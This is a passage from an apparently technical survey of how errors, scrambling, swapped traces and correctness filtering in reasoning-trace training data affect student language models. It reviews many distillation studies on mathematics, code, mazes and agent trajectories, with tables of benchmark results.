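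Havrilla and Iyer explain the difference by the earlier text the student can use. After a local error, the question and most earlier lines still support the right next step, so the student can learn to rely on several of them and ignore the wrong one. After a spreading error, all the later lines are consistent with the mistake. In the example above, the 12 in the third column doesn't fit with "write 5, carry 1", but a reader who has reached the tens line in the last column finds nothing there to contradict the lost carry.

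They recommend removing traces with many errors that spread, and think moderate local noise is harmless or even useful. They also suggest that traces from larger models have mostly local errors, because such models tend to get the outline of a solution right but make mistakes in the details. The small audit by Chandra and colleagues only partly supports this, since 4 of their 10 wrong-answer Gemma traces were wrong throughout.

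### Why a student can survive 70% random digits

Li, Cao and colleagues ran a similar test on real reasoning traces. They took the 4,618 correct-answer traces they had used to train their 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, replaced a share of the digits with random ones, which produced errors such as "1 + 1 = 3", and trained the student again. A short calculation predicts much of what they found.

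Consider one position in a trace where the right digit is 8. Let $q_d$ be the share of training traces that show digit $d$ in this situation, and $p_d$ the probability that the student gives it. The average loss at this position is

$$-\sum_{d=0}^{9} q_d \log p_d$$

which is smallest when $p_d = q_d$ for every digit. Training therefore pushes the student towards copying the frequencies in its data.

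If an experimenter randomises a share $r$ of the digits, the right digit appears with frequency $(1 - r) + r/10$, because a random draw restores it one time in ten. Every other digit appears with frequency $r/10$. At 70% corruption, the right digit has a frequency of $0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37$ and each of the other nine has 0.07, so the right digit is still about five times as likely as any other. The difference disappears only at 100%, when all ten digits have a frequency of 0.10.

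| Digits randomised | Frequency of the right digit | Frequency of each other digit | Student's average on four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 66.3 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 64.5 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 64.2 |
| 70% | 0.37 | 0.07 | 62.0 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.7 |

The student averaged 54.2 before training. When 70% of the digits in the traces were randomised, it kept about two thirds of the gain from clean traces and did almost as well as the student trained on wrong-answer traces, which averaged 63.1. On MATH500, however, it lost most of the gain, scoring 85.6 compared with 89.2 after training on clean traces and 84.8 before training. With every digit randomised, it solved only 5.4% of MATH500, presumably because it had learned to write random digits in its answers too.

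The same calculation may explain why addition collapsed at 90% corruption in the Pythia experiment. If corruption always changed a digit to a different one, the right digit and each of the nine wrong ones would appear with frequency 0.10, so the traces would contain no information about which was right. If a corrupted digit could come out unchanged, the right digit would still have a frequency of 0.19, against 0.09 for each wrong one.

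### When the mistake is always the same

Random errors are spread across nine wrong digits, so the correct digit can still be the most frequent even when most traces are wrong. A systematic error produces the same wrong digit each time. Suppose that a share $s$ of the traces drop the carry in 47 + 38 and the rest add correctly. The student's training data then has a 7 in the tens place with frequency $s$ and an 8 with frequency $1 - s$, so the wrong digit becomes the more likely one once $s$ passes one half. A set in which 60% of the traces make this mistake would teach it, although a set with 70% random digits would not.

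Among other simplifications, the calculation assumes that the student writes the digit it considers most likely. A student that instead drew digits at random with the frequencies in the table would be right only 37% of the time at 70% corruption, and almost every long solution would go wrong. The student scored 62.0, so it either mostly wrote the most likely digit or had not fully learned the frequencies. The second explanation is plausible for a model that could already do arithmetic and trained on fewer than 5,000 traces.

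It also assumes that the student averages over its examples and doesn't memorise them, but Havrilla and Iyer found a case that breaks this assumption. When they trained on noisy answers without traces, accuracy on addition fell steadily to zero as the share of noisy examples rose to 100%, and the amount of noise in each example made little difference. Those students went through their data 100 times instead of 10, at least in the noise-free runs, which may have given them time to memorise individual wrong answers.

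A further assumption is that the student can tell which situation it is in. In a corrupted trace the earlier lines are damaged as well, so the student has to recover the right digit from the question or from several unreliable lines. That is easy in column addition and harder when a step depends on a long calculation. This could be why addition failed somewhat before the calculated point at which it must fail, and why the harder tasks failed sooner.

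An experiment with GPT-4 gives some indirect support for averaging. Havrilla and Iyer put six addition traces in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it, and accuracy fell steadily towards zero as more of the six contained errors. Six examples give errors less chance to average out than the thousands used in fine-tuning, where the correct digit can still be in the majority.

The most important qualification for a developer is that correct answers have to be the majority in each type of situation, not just in the dataset as a whole. A teacher could drop the carry in only 10% of its sums and still drop it in most of the sums with three carries in a row. A student would then learn to add correctly except on long carries, and a developer who checked only the overall error rate wouldn't notice the problem. Something like this may have happened in Kabra and colleagues' reading-comprehension experiment,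 if the teacher was wrong on most of the questions that the passage didn't answer.

### True steps in the wrong places

Li, Cao and colleagues also damaged their traces without adding anything false. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model split each correct trace into steps at the points where the teacher backtracked or checked its work. They then shuffled a third, two thirds or all of the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from correct traces for other problems. They left the written-up solution after the thinking unchanged. The table gives the same four-test average as before, on which the untrained student scored 54.2 and the student trained on intact traces scored 66.3.

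| Change to the steps | A third | Two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced with foreign steps | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Changing a third of the steps in the training traces lowered the average score by 3 or 4 points, and chance could explain much of that. When a third were deleted, the whole drop came from five AIME problems. Changing two thirds of the steps removed most or all of the benefit of training. A student trained on traces with every step replaced scored below the untrained model on every test, including 77.0 against 84.8 on MATH500.

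After training on fully shuffled traces, a student opened over 92% of its answers with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. The student trained on foreign steps announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". The student trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted used reflective words 45 times as often as the untrained model and wrote nine times as much, but was no more accurate. The reflective words themselves mattered little, since a student trained on traces without any of them still averaged 63.0.

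Each foreign step was coherent and came from a trace with a correct answer. A checker that read the steps one at a time would have found almost nothing wrong, yet these traces harmed the student more than traces with most of their digits scrambled. This is probably because each step in a trace should depend on the ones before it. Scrambling digits damages a small part of each line but leaves the sequence of ideas in place, while foreign steps break that sequence at every join. Errors that spread have a similar effect because they disconnect the later lines from the question.

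Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content has minimal impact. But randomising 70% of the digits changes much less text than replacing 67% of the steps, because digits are only a small part of a long trace. Deleting steps also shortens the traces, and the same student model had done badly after training on short conventional solutions. Replacing steps with foreign ones is better evidence because it kept the traces at about their original length.

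### Traces with no sound plan

In the tests so far, the damaged traces usually still showed a correct method. Chandra and colleagues tested traces without one. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT write one completely flawed solution to each MATH training problem, and had it try again whenever a solution reached the right answer by accident. The resulting solutions contained invented formulas and false lemmas. The researchers mixed these solutions in different proportions with the same model's correct-answer traces and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

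| Share of flawed traces | Best score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| 25% | 18 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 75% | 12 |
| 100% | 8 |

For comparison, the student scores 12% before training and 17% after training on human solutions. When three-quarters of the traces were flawed, training left the student no better than before, and when all of them were flawed, it made the student worse.

Chandra and colleagues describe a 25% share of deliberately flawed traces as tolerable because the resulting score, 18%, is level with the result for human solutions. Against the fairer comparison, clean traces from the same teacher, that share lowered the score by 5 points and removed nearly all the advantage over human solutions. The decline is gradual, with each extra quarter lowering the score by 2 to 5 points. Ordinary wrong-answer traces from this teacher gave 19%, about what the table would predict for a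 mixture that was one-fifth nonsense. Although every one of these traces had a wrong answer, they were much less harmful than the deliberately flawed ones.

The majority calculation would suggest that a student could tolerate 25% or even 50% flawed traces if their flaws were all different. This student may have failed to do so partly because the flaws were not independent. A single model wrote all the flawed traces to the same instruction, so they probably share habits, such as adding operations that the problem doesn't need. The student was also much weaker than the one in the digit experiment, but neither team tested both students on both types of noise, so the effect of student strength remains a guess.

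### Traces about a different problem

Some experiments go further and pair each problem with a trace that has nothing to do with it, while keeping the right answer. The models behind *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* are an example. They have 124 million parameters and learned from scratch on synthetic word problems of up to fifteen operations. The average of 82% correct after training on swapped traces hides a steep decline:

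| Training traces | All problems up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| Tokens scrambled, 10% dose | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| Tokens scrambled, 30% dose | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |

With swapped traces, the model correctly answered nearly every problem of up to four operations but only 20% of those with fifteen. Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the model had learned almost nothing about long problems. The swap did no harm on short problems because they don't need written working, but on long ones it left the model with no usable trace to build on.

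Scrambling gave a milder version of the same pattern. A 10% dose was harmless even on problems longer than any in training, although none of the model's traces passed a mechanical check. A 30% dose lowered accuracy on fifteen-operation problems by 24 points, although average accuracy was still 98.6%. Small losses of reliability add up over a long solution. If each operation succeeded 98% of the time, independently of the others, all fifteen would succeed only 74% of the time.

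Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, give a general form of this argument. They prove that a model's error on a multi-step problem is at most the sum of its errors on the separate steps, multiplied by a constant that doesn't depend on the number of steps. They also construct a task in which every step's mistake reaches the final answer, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps. A benchmark of short problems can therefore miss damage from noisy traces.

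Mazes gave a more surprising result. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. The traces recorded the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm, and a program could check every line. Some models trained on each maze with its own trace and others on traces shuffled between mazes. In both cases the correct path came at the end. One pair of models trained on mazes without loops, and another on mazes with randomly placed walls. These are their scores on new mazes of the same type, in percent:

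| Training traces | Mazes without loops | Mazes with random walls |
|---|---|---|
| From the same maze | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| From another maze | 83.3 | 89.1 |

A model trained on the loop-free mazes without any traces scored 10.0%, so even irrelevant traces helped a lot. In a second run of the random-wall experiment from a different starting point, the swapped traces led again, 86.8% to 64.9%, so their lead wasn't luck.

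Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces, using a smaller set of 50,000 loop-free mazes. Accuracy fell to 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. When all were swapped, accuracy matched or beat that of the model trained on intact traces. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. With a mixed set, the model can't predict whether its trace will be useful, while training on a fully swapped set teaches it to find the path from the maze alone.

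These models were trained from scratch, so they are a poor guide to fine-tuning. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on a large body of text, on 50,000 loop-free mazes with traces in plain English. They tested it on new mazes of that type and on two other types, one with long corridors and one with open, cave-like spaces.

| Fine-tuning data | Same type of maze | Long corridors | Cave-like |
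|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| Paths without traces | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Matching traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

They read this as support for their main result, because swapped traces took the model from 1.3% to 98.0%. But the paths alone took it to 99.7%, so the swapped traces added nothing, and on the cave-like mazes they lowered the score by 23 points. Matching traces scored 21 points higher than paths alone on long corridors, but they also did worse than paths alone on the cave-like mazes. For this pretrained student, it did matter whether a trace matched its maze.

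Swapped traces probably did much less harm than deliberately flawed ones because every example with a swapped trace still ended in the right answer. The maze models could learn to ignore the trace's content and work out the solution from the problem. Gemma-2-2B could not, because each flawed trace led to a wrong answer that the model was trained to write.

### Wrong details in a fixed procedure

Some tasks always call for the same few steps, and for these the student may need to learn only the procedure. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) studied one such task, deciding whether two numbers in a company's financial documents refer to the same fact. The steps in a good explanation are to locate each number, work out what it measures, match names such as "the company" to the firm they refer to, and give a verdict.

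One study fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 explanations written by professional annotators. It then trained a second model on the same explanations after GPT-4.1 had rewritten a quarter of them to be wrong while following the same procedure. The second model scored about 2 points lower on F1, which combines the share of claimed matches that are real with the share of real matches found. The number of explanations had a much larger effect. On company annual reports, a model trained on 10,000 explanations scored 59.4, while one trained on 1,000 scored 49.1.

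Pang and colleagues then gave both models reinforcement learning on 100,000 further questions, rewarding them only for correct verdicts. The gap closed, with the model that had seen wrong explanations scoring 77.7 and the other 77.2. They infer that the procedure matters far more than the quality of individual explanations. The experiment was a weak test of this, however, because reinforcement learning with no explanations at all reached 74.3. The explanations added only about 3 points to the final score, so errors in a quarter of them could hardly have lowered it much. Pang and colleagues also limit the claim to tasks with a fixed procedure, excluding open-ended mathematics and programming, where each problem may need a different plan.

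## What a correctness filter removes

Training on wrong-answer traces alone can improve a student model, but developers must decide whether to train on all the traces their teacher model has generated or remove the wrong ones first. In experiments comparing these options, filtering has sometimes done much worse than keeping everything, sometimes about the same, and occasionally better. One reason the results vary is that a correctness filter also removes some questions entirely, mostly hard ones.

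### Contest programs that failed their tests

Ahmad and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons while building their programming dataset. They took 445,618 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to problems from CodeContests and ran each on up to 50 of the collection's test cases. About a third, 151,251, passed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on all the solutions, on those that passed, and on an equal number that failed.

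| Training set | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

Filtering lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 7.1 points. A student trained on failed programs outscored one trained on an equal-sized set of correct programs by 5.3 points, or about 15 of the 279 test problems. Ahmad and colleagues averaged 64 attempts at each problem, so random variation in the students' answers doesn't explain gaps this large. The order was the same on the CodeContests benchmark, but the students trained on correct and failed programs scored only 0.2 points apart.

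The two sets contained different questions. When Ahmad and colleagues sorted the solutions into four difficulty levels, the failures were skewed towards harder problems, as one would expect, because the teacher succeeds much more often on easy ones. They conclude that a student can learn from a strong teacher's unsuccessful attempt at a hard problem.

The experiment lacks a student trained on 151,251 solutions drawn at random from the whole set, which would show how much of the 7.1-point loss came from having fewer solutions and how much from having easier questions. The student trained on failures is a rough substitute. It had no more data than the student trained on correct solutions, yet it came within 1.8 points of the student trained on everything, which suggests that the questions mattered more than the number of solutions.

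### How the filter changes the questions

Suppose a teacher model answers 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones, once each, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. The filter keeps 900 easy traces and 200 hard ones, so the hard share falls from 50% to 18%. It discards 100 easy traces and 800 hard ones, so the discarded set is 89% hard. Comparing equal-size samples of the kept and discarded traces therefore also compares a mostly easy dataset with a mostly hard one.

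In general, if $H$ and $E$ are the numbers of hard and easy traces, and $p_H$ and $p_E$ are the teacher's success rates on them, then

$$\frac{H_{\text{kept}}}{E_{\text{kept}}} = \frac{H}{E} \times \frac{p_H}{p_E}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 1 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22, or two hard traces for every nine easy ones. The mix doesn't change if the teacher is equally good at both kinds of question. With DeepSeek-R1's actual success rates on LiveCodeBench (98.5% on easy problems, 79.8% on medium and 37.4% on hard), filtering a dataset with equal numbers of each would reduce the share of hard problems from 33% to 17%.

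A correctness filter removes long traces along with the hard questions. Wu and colleagues sorted one of their models' answers to 268 LiveCodeBench problems by length. Filtering these answers for correctness would delete 3 of the 79 under 10,000 tokens (4%) and 71 of the 96 between 20,000 and 32,000 tokens (74%).

Asking the teacher several times helps only if the developer changes what the filter keeps. If it keeps every passing answer, easy questions still contribute 90 traces for every 20 from the hard ones, however many times the teacher tries. If it keeps one passing answer per question, a hard question survives as long as any attempt succeeds, which happens with probability $1 - 0.8^k$ after $k$ attempts. In the same invented example this gives:

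| Attempts per question | Hard questions with a right answer | Hard share, keeping one answer per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 18% |
| 4 | 590 | 37% |
| 8 | 832 | 45% |
| 16 | 972 | 49% |

This calculation is optimistic because it gives every hard question the same 20% chance. If the teacher could always solve 200 of the hard questions and never solve the other 800, extra attempts would recover nothing. Ahmad and colleagues' set had roughly 34 solutions per problem, and their filter kept every one that passed, so extra attempts don't restore the balance in their experiment.

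### Filtering answers and choosing questions

The answer-filtering test by Guha and colleagues is easier to interpret because it had a random control. The first student in the table trained on all 63,200 of DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics questions, and each of the others trained on 31,600 of them. The overall score averages eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

| Filter on the answers | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Science |
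|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (63,200 answers) | 41.9 | 65.6 | 15.2 | 46.4 |
| Random removal | 41.6 | 64.8 | 14.9 | 46.7 |
| Keep the shortest | 41.1 | 63.7 | 14.8 | 46.7 |
| Remove non-English answers | 41.1 | 63.1 | 14.2 | 48.6 |
| GPT verification | 40.0 | 61.4 | 13.1 | 48.3 |
| Remove long paragraphs | 38.0 | 64.5 | 5.7 | 46.8 |

Verification by a GPT model, the only filter here meant to select for correctness, scored 1.6 points below random removal. The standard errors are 0.4 to 0.5 points, so the gap is about two and a half times its own standard error. This small loss may be partly chance, but it gives no sign that verification helped. The loss was 3.4 points on the mathematics tests, even though the training data were mathematics, while science scores rose slightly.

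The unfiltered student's extra data and computation mattered little, since doubling the data raised the score by only 0.3 points over random removal.

On code and science data, the best filters did not check whether answers were correct. For code, the best filter was a small text classifier that Guha and colleagues had trained to distinguish DeepSeek-R1's answers to contest problems from GPT-4o-mini's, so it mostly measured how much an answer resembled a reasoning model's writing. For science, keeping the longest answers worked best. Neither filter clearly beat using all the answers, and Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final recipe.

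The choice of questions had a much larger effect. Across Guha and colleagues' 27 programming sources, scores ranged from 21.6 to 38.8, a gap of 17.2 points. The gap between mathematics sources was almost 14 points. Some of this may come from repetition, because the team reused questions from smaller sources to reach 31,600. The best sources included code-golf puzzles (challenges to write the shortest program) from StackExchange and the contest problems that Ahmad and colleagues had collected.

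The best programming source alone gave an overall score of 39.9, and the best two together gave 41.3. Adding more sources lowered the score to 38.6 with four, 37.0 with eight and 36.4 with sixteen. This doesn't contradict the value of variety within a source, and Guha and colleagues ranked each added source below the ones already in the mix.

Their best question filters, which favoured hard questions, also beat random choice by 4 to 6 points. A correctness filter applied afterwards partly undoes this selection, because it deletes every failed answer and hard questions have the most of them.

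### An earlier result from the same project

A few months before, the OpenThoughts project had reported that unverified traces can do harm. In Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*, a post by one of the groups behind the project, the team compared training on the verified examples of OpenThoughts-114k with training on all 173,000 answers that it had before the filter. These are the scores on the model page, Hugging Face's *OpenThinker-32B-Unverified*:

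| Student and data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, first paper | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, verified | 66.7 | 53.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 | 68.9 |
| 32B, everything | 60.7 | 44.0 | 90.0 | 60.6 | 69.2 |
| 7B, verified | 31.3 | 30.7 | 84.4 | 38.9 | 41.8 |
| 7B, everything | 34.0 | 29.3 | 83.0 | 39.4 | 43.8 |

The harm is confined to the 32-billion-parameter student and to AIME. Averaged over five runs, that student lost fewer than two problems out of 30 on the 2024 exam and fewer than two out of 15 on the 2025 exam. On the three larger tests, the verified and unverified students scored within a point of each other. The 7-billion-parameter student did slightly better on three tests and slightly worse on two when trained on the unfiltered data.

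Bespoke Labs also trained the two large students differently, using 32 graphics processors for the verified model and 384 older ones for the unverified model. The unverified run processed 384 examples per update, so three passes over its data took only about 1,350 updates. The verified run probably used smaller batches and made more updates. The unverified student's AIME score could have been lowered by either the extra wrong answers in its data or training with large batches and few updates.

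Student size may explain why the project's two findings differ. The later experiments used a 7-billion-parameter student, and the earlier ones found no consistent harm at that size either. OpenThoughts2, the version in between, mixed 600,000 verified examples with 200,000 unverified ones. Nobody in the project appears to have repeated the comparison on a large student with matched training runs, so a filter could help large students and make no difference to small ones.

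### When the check is wrong

Every filter in these experiments relies on a checker that makes mistakes, and its verdict can depend heavily on which tests it runs. Ahmad and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's programs for CodeContests pass the public tests on 61.9% of problems, the private tests on 38.4%, and all available tests on 26.2%. A filter that used only the public tests would therefore keep more than twice as many programs as one that used them all. Their own filter ran at most 50 tests per problem, although problems have an average of about 193 generated tests, so some of the 151,251 programs it marked correct probably have undetected bugs.

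Rule-based checkers can also reject an answer that is equivalent to the reference, and superficial cues can sway a model acting as judge, according to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026). The paper recommends that anyone who reports correctness also report how the checker extracted the answer, which version of the checker ran, and how it is known to fail.

Bespoke Labs ran into this problem. When the team compared mathematics answers with the reference solutions using a language model instead of a strict parsing program, more answers passed and the resulting student models were better. The language model may have let in some wrong answers, but it also accepted correct ones in unusual forms that the program rejected, and the extra examples helped the students more than any added errors hurt them. A comparison of whole datasets can therefore favor not filtering because the filter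 was poor, even if wrong answers do some harm.

### Small mathematics sets

Unfiltered data did much better than filtered data in *Hint Tuning*, but the comparison is weak evidence. The researchers fine-tuned a reasoning model to give shorter answers, using a thousand traces in one run and only the 421 with correct answers in another. They tested both versions on AIME 2025 and on problems from HMMT 2025, a university-run contest for high-school students.

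| Training set | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 40.0 | 22,000 |
| 421 correct traces | 43.3 | 33.3 | 8,100 |
| All 1,000 traces | 50.0 | 53.3 | 7,500 |

Each test has 30 problems, so the unfiltered student's lead is two problems on AIME and six on HMMT. Both students did far worse on AIME than the model did before training, so this experiment measures how much ability a model keeps when it learns to write less, not how well training teaches a model to reason.

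The HMMT result may also be a lucky run. The untrained scores here closely match those of Qwen3-4B-Thinking in a more careful test elsewhere in *Hint Tuning*, which sampled 16 answers per problem. In that test, the student trained on the full set scored 59.4% on AIME 2025 and 32.7% on HMMT, compared with 50.0% and 53.3% here. If it is the same student, its 20-point HMMT advantage disappears, since the student trained on correct traces scored 33.3%.

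The researchers attribute their result to the filter's removal of long attempts. As evidence, they cite a chart in which the lengths of the correct-answer traces vary much less, but according to its caption, the chart compares their dataset with DeepSeek traces, not filtered with unfiltered data. Their explanation is still plausible because models tend to fail on the problems that make them write the most, as in Wu and colleagues' LiveCodeBench answers. The experiment also has no random set of 421 traces for comparison, so dataset size could account for any real difference.

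Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) ran a better-measured test on harder problems in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*. Their teacher, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, attempted 2,500 problems from AIME and from olympiads that require written proofs, and solved 768. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on either all the attempts or only the 768 successes. They then tested it with 8 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems and 32 at each of 45 proof problems.

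| Training set | Traces | AIME 2024–2026 | Average proof score (0 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 2,500 | 60.6 | 0.97 |
| Successful attempts | 768 | 59.9 | 1.04 |
| Repaired attempts | 2,009 | 64.4 | 1.15 |

Dropping 69% of the traces made almost no difference. The student trained on the filtered traces scored 0.7 points lower on AIME and 0.07 higher on proofs, differences too small to distinguish from chance. The filter was stricter than a check on the final answer, because a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each written solution with a reference solution several times and accepted it only if every verdict agreed. The 1,732 rejected traces either had no effect or helped and hurt by about the same amount.

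The last row of the table comes from a third option, in which Mahdavi and colleagues repair failed traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the reference solution to find the last paragraph that made progress in the attempt. A program replaces everything after that paragraph with a hint in the teacher's own style, and the teacher continues from there. If the teacher gets stuck again, the next hint reveals more. This produced complete solutions to 2,130 problems, and 2,009 remained after the team removed those with visible defects.

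The student trained on repaired traces scored higher than the other two. It did better than the student trained on all attempts on 33 of the 45 proof problems and worse on 12. This is consistent with the idea that filtering deprives students of the hard questions, since repair keeps those questions and replaces the failed ending. It doesn't prove it, because the hints also gave the traces information from the reference solutions that the teacher didn't have.

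A smaller result on proofs, however, favors filtering. *QED-Nano* (2026) compares two training sets for a 4-billion-parameter model that writes olympiad proofs, the full set of 7,500 examples and a subset of 4,300 correct solutions, one for each problem. The smaller set gave a higher final score on IMO-ProofBench, a collection of olympiad proof problems. The filter removed both wrong proofs and repeated problems, so either change could be responsible.

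### Choosing the best of eight answers

Wu and colleagues report the clearest gain from verification. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on solutions to 64,000 programming tasks invented by language models. The model scored 47.0% on LiveCodeBench when trained on raw solutions and 53.4% when trained on verified ones. They report uncertainties of about 2 points for their main models, so the 6.4-point gap is probably real.

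Their voting procedure picks the best of eight solutions to each task instead of deleting failures. A hard task can therefore stay in the dataset with a better solution than a single attempt would have produced, whereas a plain filter would often delete the task. In the invented example earlier, keeping one answer from eight attempts per question raised the share of hard questions in the dataset from 18% to 45%.

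This would explain why verification helped here and filtering hurt Ahmad and colleagues' student, but Wu and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish it, because their procedure also deletes tasks. It splits the test inputs into two halves, finds the best solution on each half, and discards the task if the two solutions differ. Elsewhere they describe a looser version, in which the chosen solution only has to perform competitively on the second half. They don't report how many tasks this step removed. Their separate GPT-5 solvability check removed over a third of the tasks.

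A fair test of answer selection needs both students to train on the same 64,000 tasks, and Wu and colleagues never state that theirs did. If the raw solutions came from tasks that had not gone through these checks, the raw set would contain more ambiguous and unsolvable tasks as well as worse programs. Some of the 6.4-point gap would then come from the difference in tasks. The two sets were the same size, so the result shows that verified data beat raw data at equal size. It doesn't show that a developer with eight solutions per task should discard seven, because no student trained on all eight.

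When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the candidates, the selected solution passed all of the voted tests on only 23.7% of tasks. A stricter filter that required a perfect score would have removed the other three quarters. These figures may be unreliable, because the same numbers also appear in the paper as a measure of DeepSeek-R1's own attempts, and because voted tests are sometimes wrong.

Verification took a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues generated 1.6 million long traces and ran programs about 24 million times to produce 200,000 verified examples, or eight traces and 120 runs per example kept. They regard this as a one-time effort and describe training on raw solutions as the alternative that needs less computation.

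The traces generated for verification could instead have covered more tasks. With one solution per task, Wu and colleagues' student improved from 43.7% with 32,000 tasks to 62.7% with 200,000, a gain of 19 points from about six times as many tasks. Verification gained 6.4 points from eight times as many traces. The comparison is rough, since inventing and checking new tasks also costs money and a larger set takes longer to train on. Still, a team with a fixed budget for teacher output might do better to spend it on new tasks.

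Their other experiments support this for programming. With the total fixed at 64,000 examples, 64,000 tasks with one solution each trained a better student than 16,000 tasks with four, which beat 8,000 tasks with eight. Guha and colleagues found no such pattern in science data, where a student trained on sixteen answers per question scored 36.2 overall and one trained on a single answer per question scored 35.0. Losing questions to a filter probably hurts the student more in a field where each new problem calls for a new algorithm.

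### Failed attempts by agents

In 2026, several groups repeated the whole-set comparison on agent trajectories, which record a model's reasoning, commands and results as it works through a task such as fixing a bug or configuring a server. Trajectories are longer than most mathematics traces, and a trajectory can fail its final test after dozens of useful steps.

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports the largest loss from filtering. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on trajectories from synthetic command-line tasks and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model solved 12.4% of the benchmark after training on all the trajectories, 6.7% after training on those that ran to completion, and 5.1% after training on the 83,448 that succeeded. The success filter discarded more than half of the data, and the researchers attribute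 the drop to this loss of volume. They did not test a random subset of the same size, so the removal of harder tasks could also be part of the reason.

*Terminal-World* (2026) gives some evidence that the failures themselves matter. In its experiments with 8- and 14-billion-parameter students on similar tasks, removing the failed trajectories hurt performance more than shrinking the dataset did. The paper suggests that the failures cover harder tasks and contain more examples of noticing and correcting an error. The second point applies especially to agents, which get an error message after a mistake and have to respond to it.

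*SERA* (2026) found that the strictness of the correctness check made no visible difference when training models to fix bugs in real software projects. Researchers varied the threshold for accepting a trajectory from no check to the strictest one, and trained a student on each selection at several dataset sizes. At any given size, all the students scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs, so the passing trajectories were no better as training data than the unchecked ones. A filter that shrank the dataset would then deprive a student of whatever it could have learned from the removed examples.

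Filtering did as well or better in two other projects. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares all of a teacher's trajectories with those that passed a verifier, using command-line tasks built by two methods, one of which produced harder tasks. In *Dockerless* (2026), researchers collected 16,000 bug-fixing trajectories without setting up the software needed to run each project, then kept the 4,000 that a verifier model ranked highest. They report scores on three versions of SWE-bench.

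| Test | Trajectories | All | Random 4,000 | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminal-Universe*, easier tasks | 35,100, filtered to 25,400 | 56.0 | – | 56.4 |
| *Terminal-Universe*, harder tasks | 7,100, filtered to 3,500 | 53.2 | – | 55.4 |
| *Dockerless*, SWE-bench Verified | 16,000, filtered to 4,000 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 60.6 |
| *Dockerless*, SWE-bench Multilingual | 16,000, filtered to 4,000 | 41.3 | 44.3 | 47.7 |
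| *Dockerless*, SWE-bench Pro | 16,000, filtered to 4,000 | 31.9 | 32.0 | 35.3 |

The differences in *Terminal-Universe* are within the reported uncertainties of 2 to 3 points. *Terminal-Universe* argues that filtering matters more for harder tasks, and the 2.2-point gap on those tasks is consistent with that claim but too small to establish it. The half of the harder trajectories that the filter removed added no measurable benefit, so removing them at least saved training time.

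The *Dockerless* results are the best evidence for filtering among these agent experiments, because the filtered set beat both a random set of the same size and the full set on all three benchmarks. Training on the full set did not improve the student. On the multilingual benchmark, the student trained on all 16,000 trajectories scored 3 points below the one trained on a random quarter of them.

This student already solved at least 58.8% of SWE-bench Verified before fine-tuning, so it may have learned little from an average trajectory. The 8-billion-parameter student in the Terminal-Bench experiment started much lower and could learn from almost anything, including failures. Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiments fit the same pattern, since filtering helped most when the teacher was much weaker than the student. Keeping only the top-ranked quarter is also stricter than requiring a pass,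 so it may have selected unusually clean work, while an ordinary check would have kept anything that happened to succeed.

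## Consistency, format and fit to the student

Some filters select traces by length, language, layout or probability under the student model, regardless of whether the traces are correct.

Format can matter a lot even when the content stays the same. When Havrilla and Iyer trained their small Pythia model on five-digit sums with only the answers, it got 25% of new sums right. Putting a space between the digits, so that 4821 became 4 8 2 1, raised this to 94%. The model normally reads several digits as one token, and the spaces gave each digit its own token. With worked traces, the same change raised accuracy by only 5 points, from 95% to 100%, probably because the traces already listed the digits one by one.

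### Traces with missing lines

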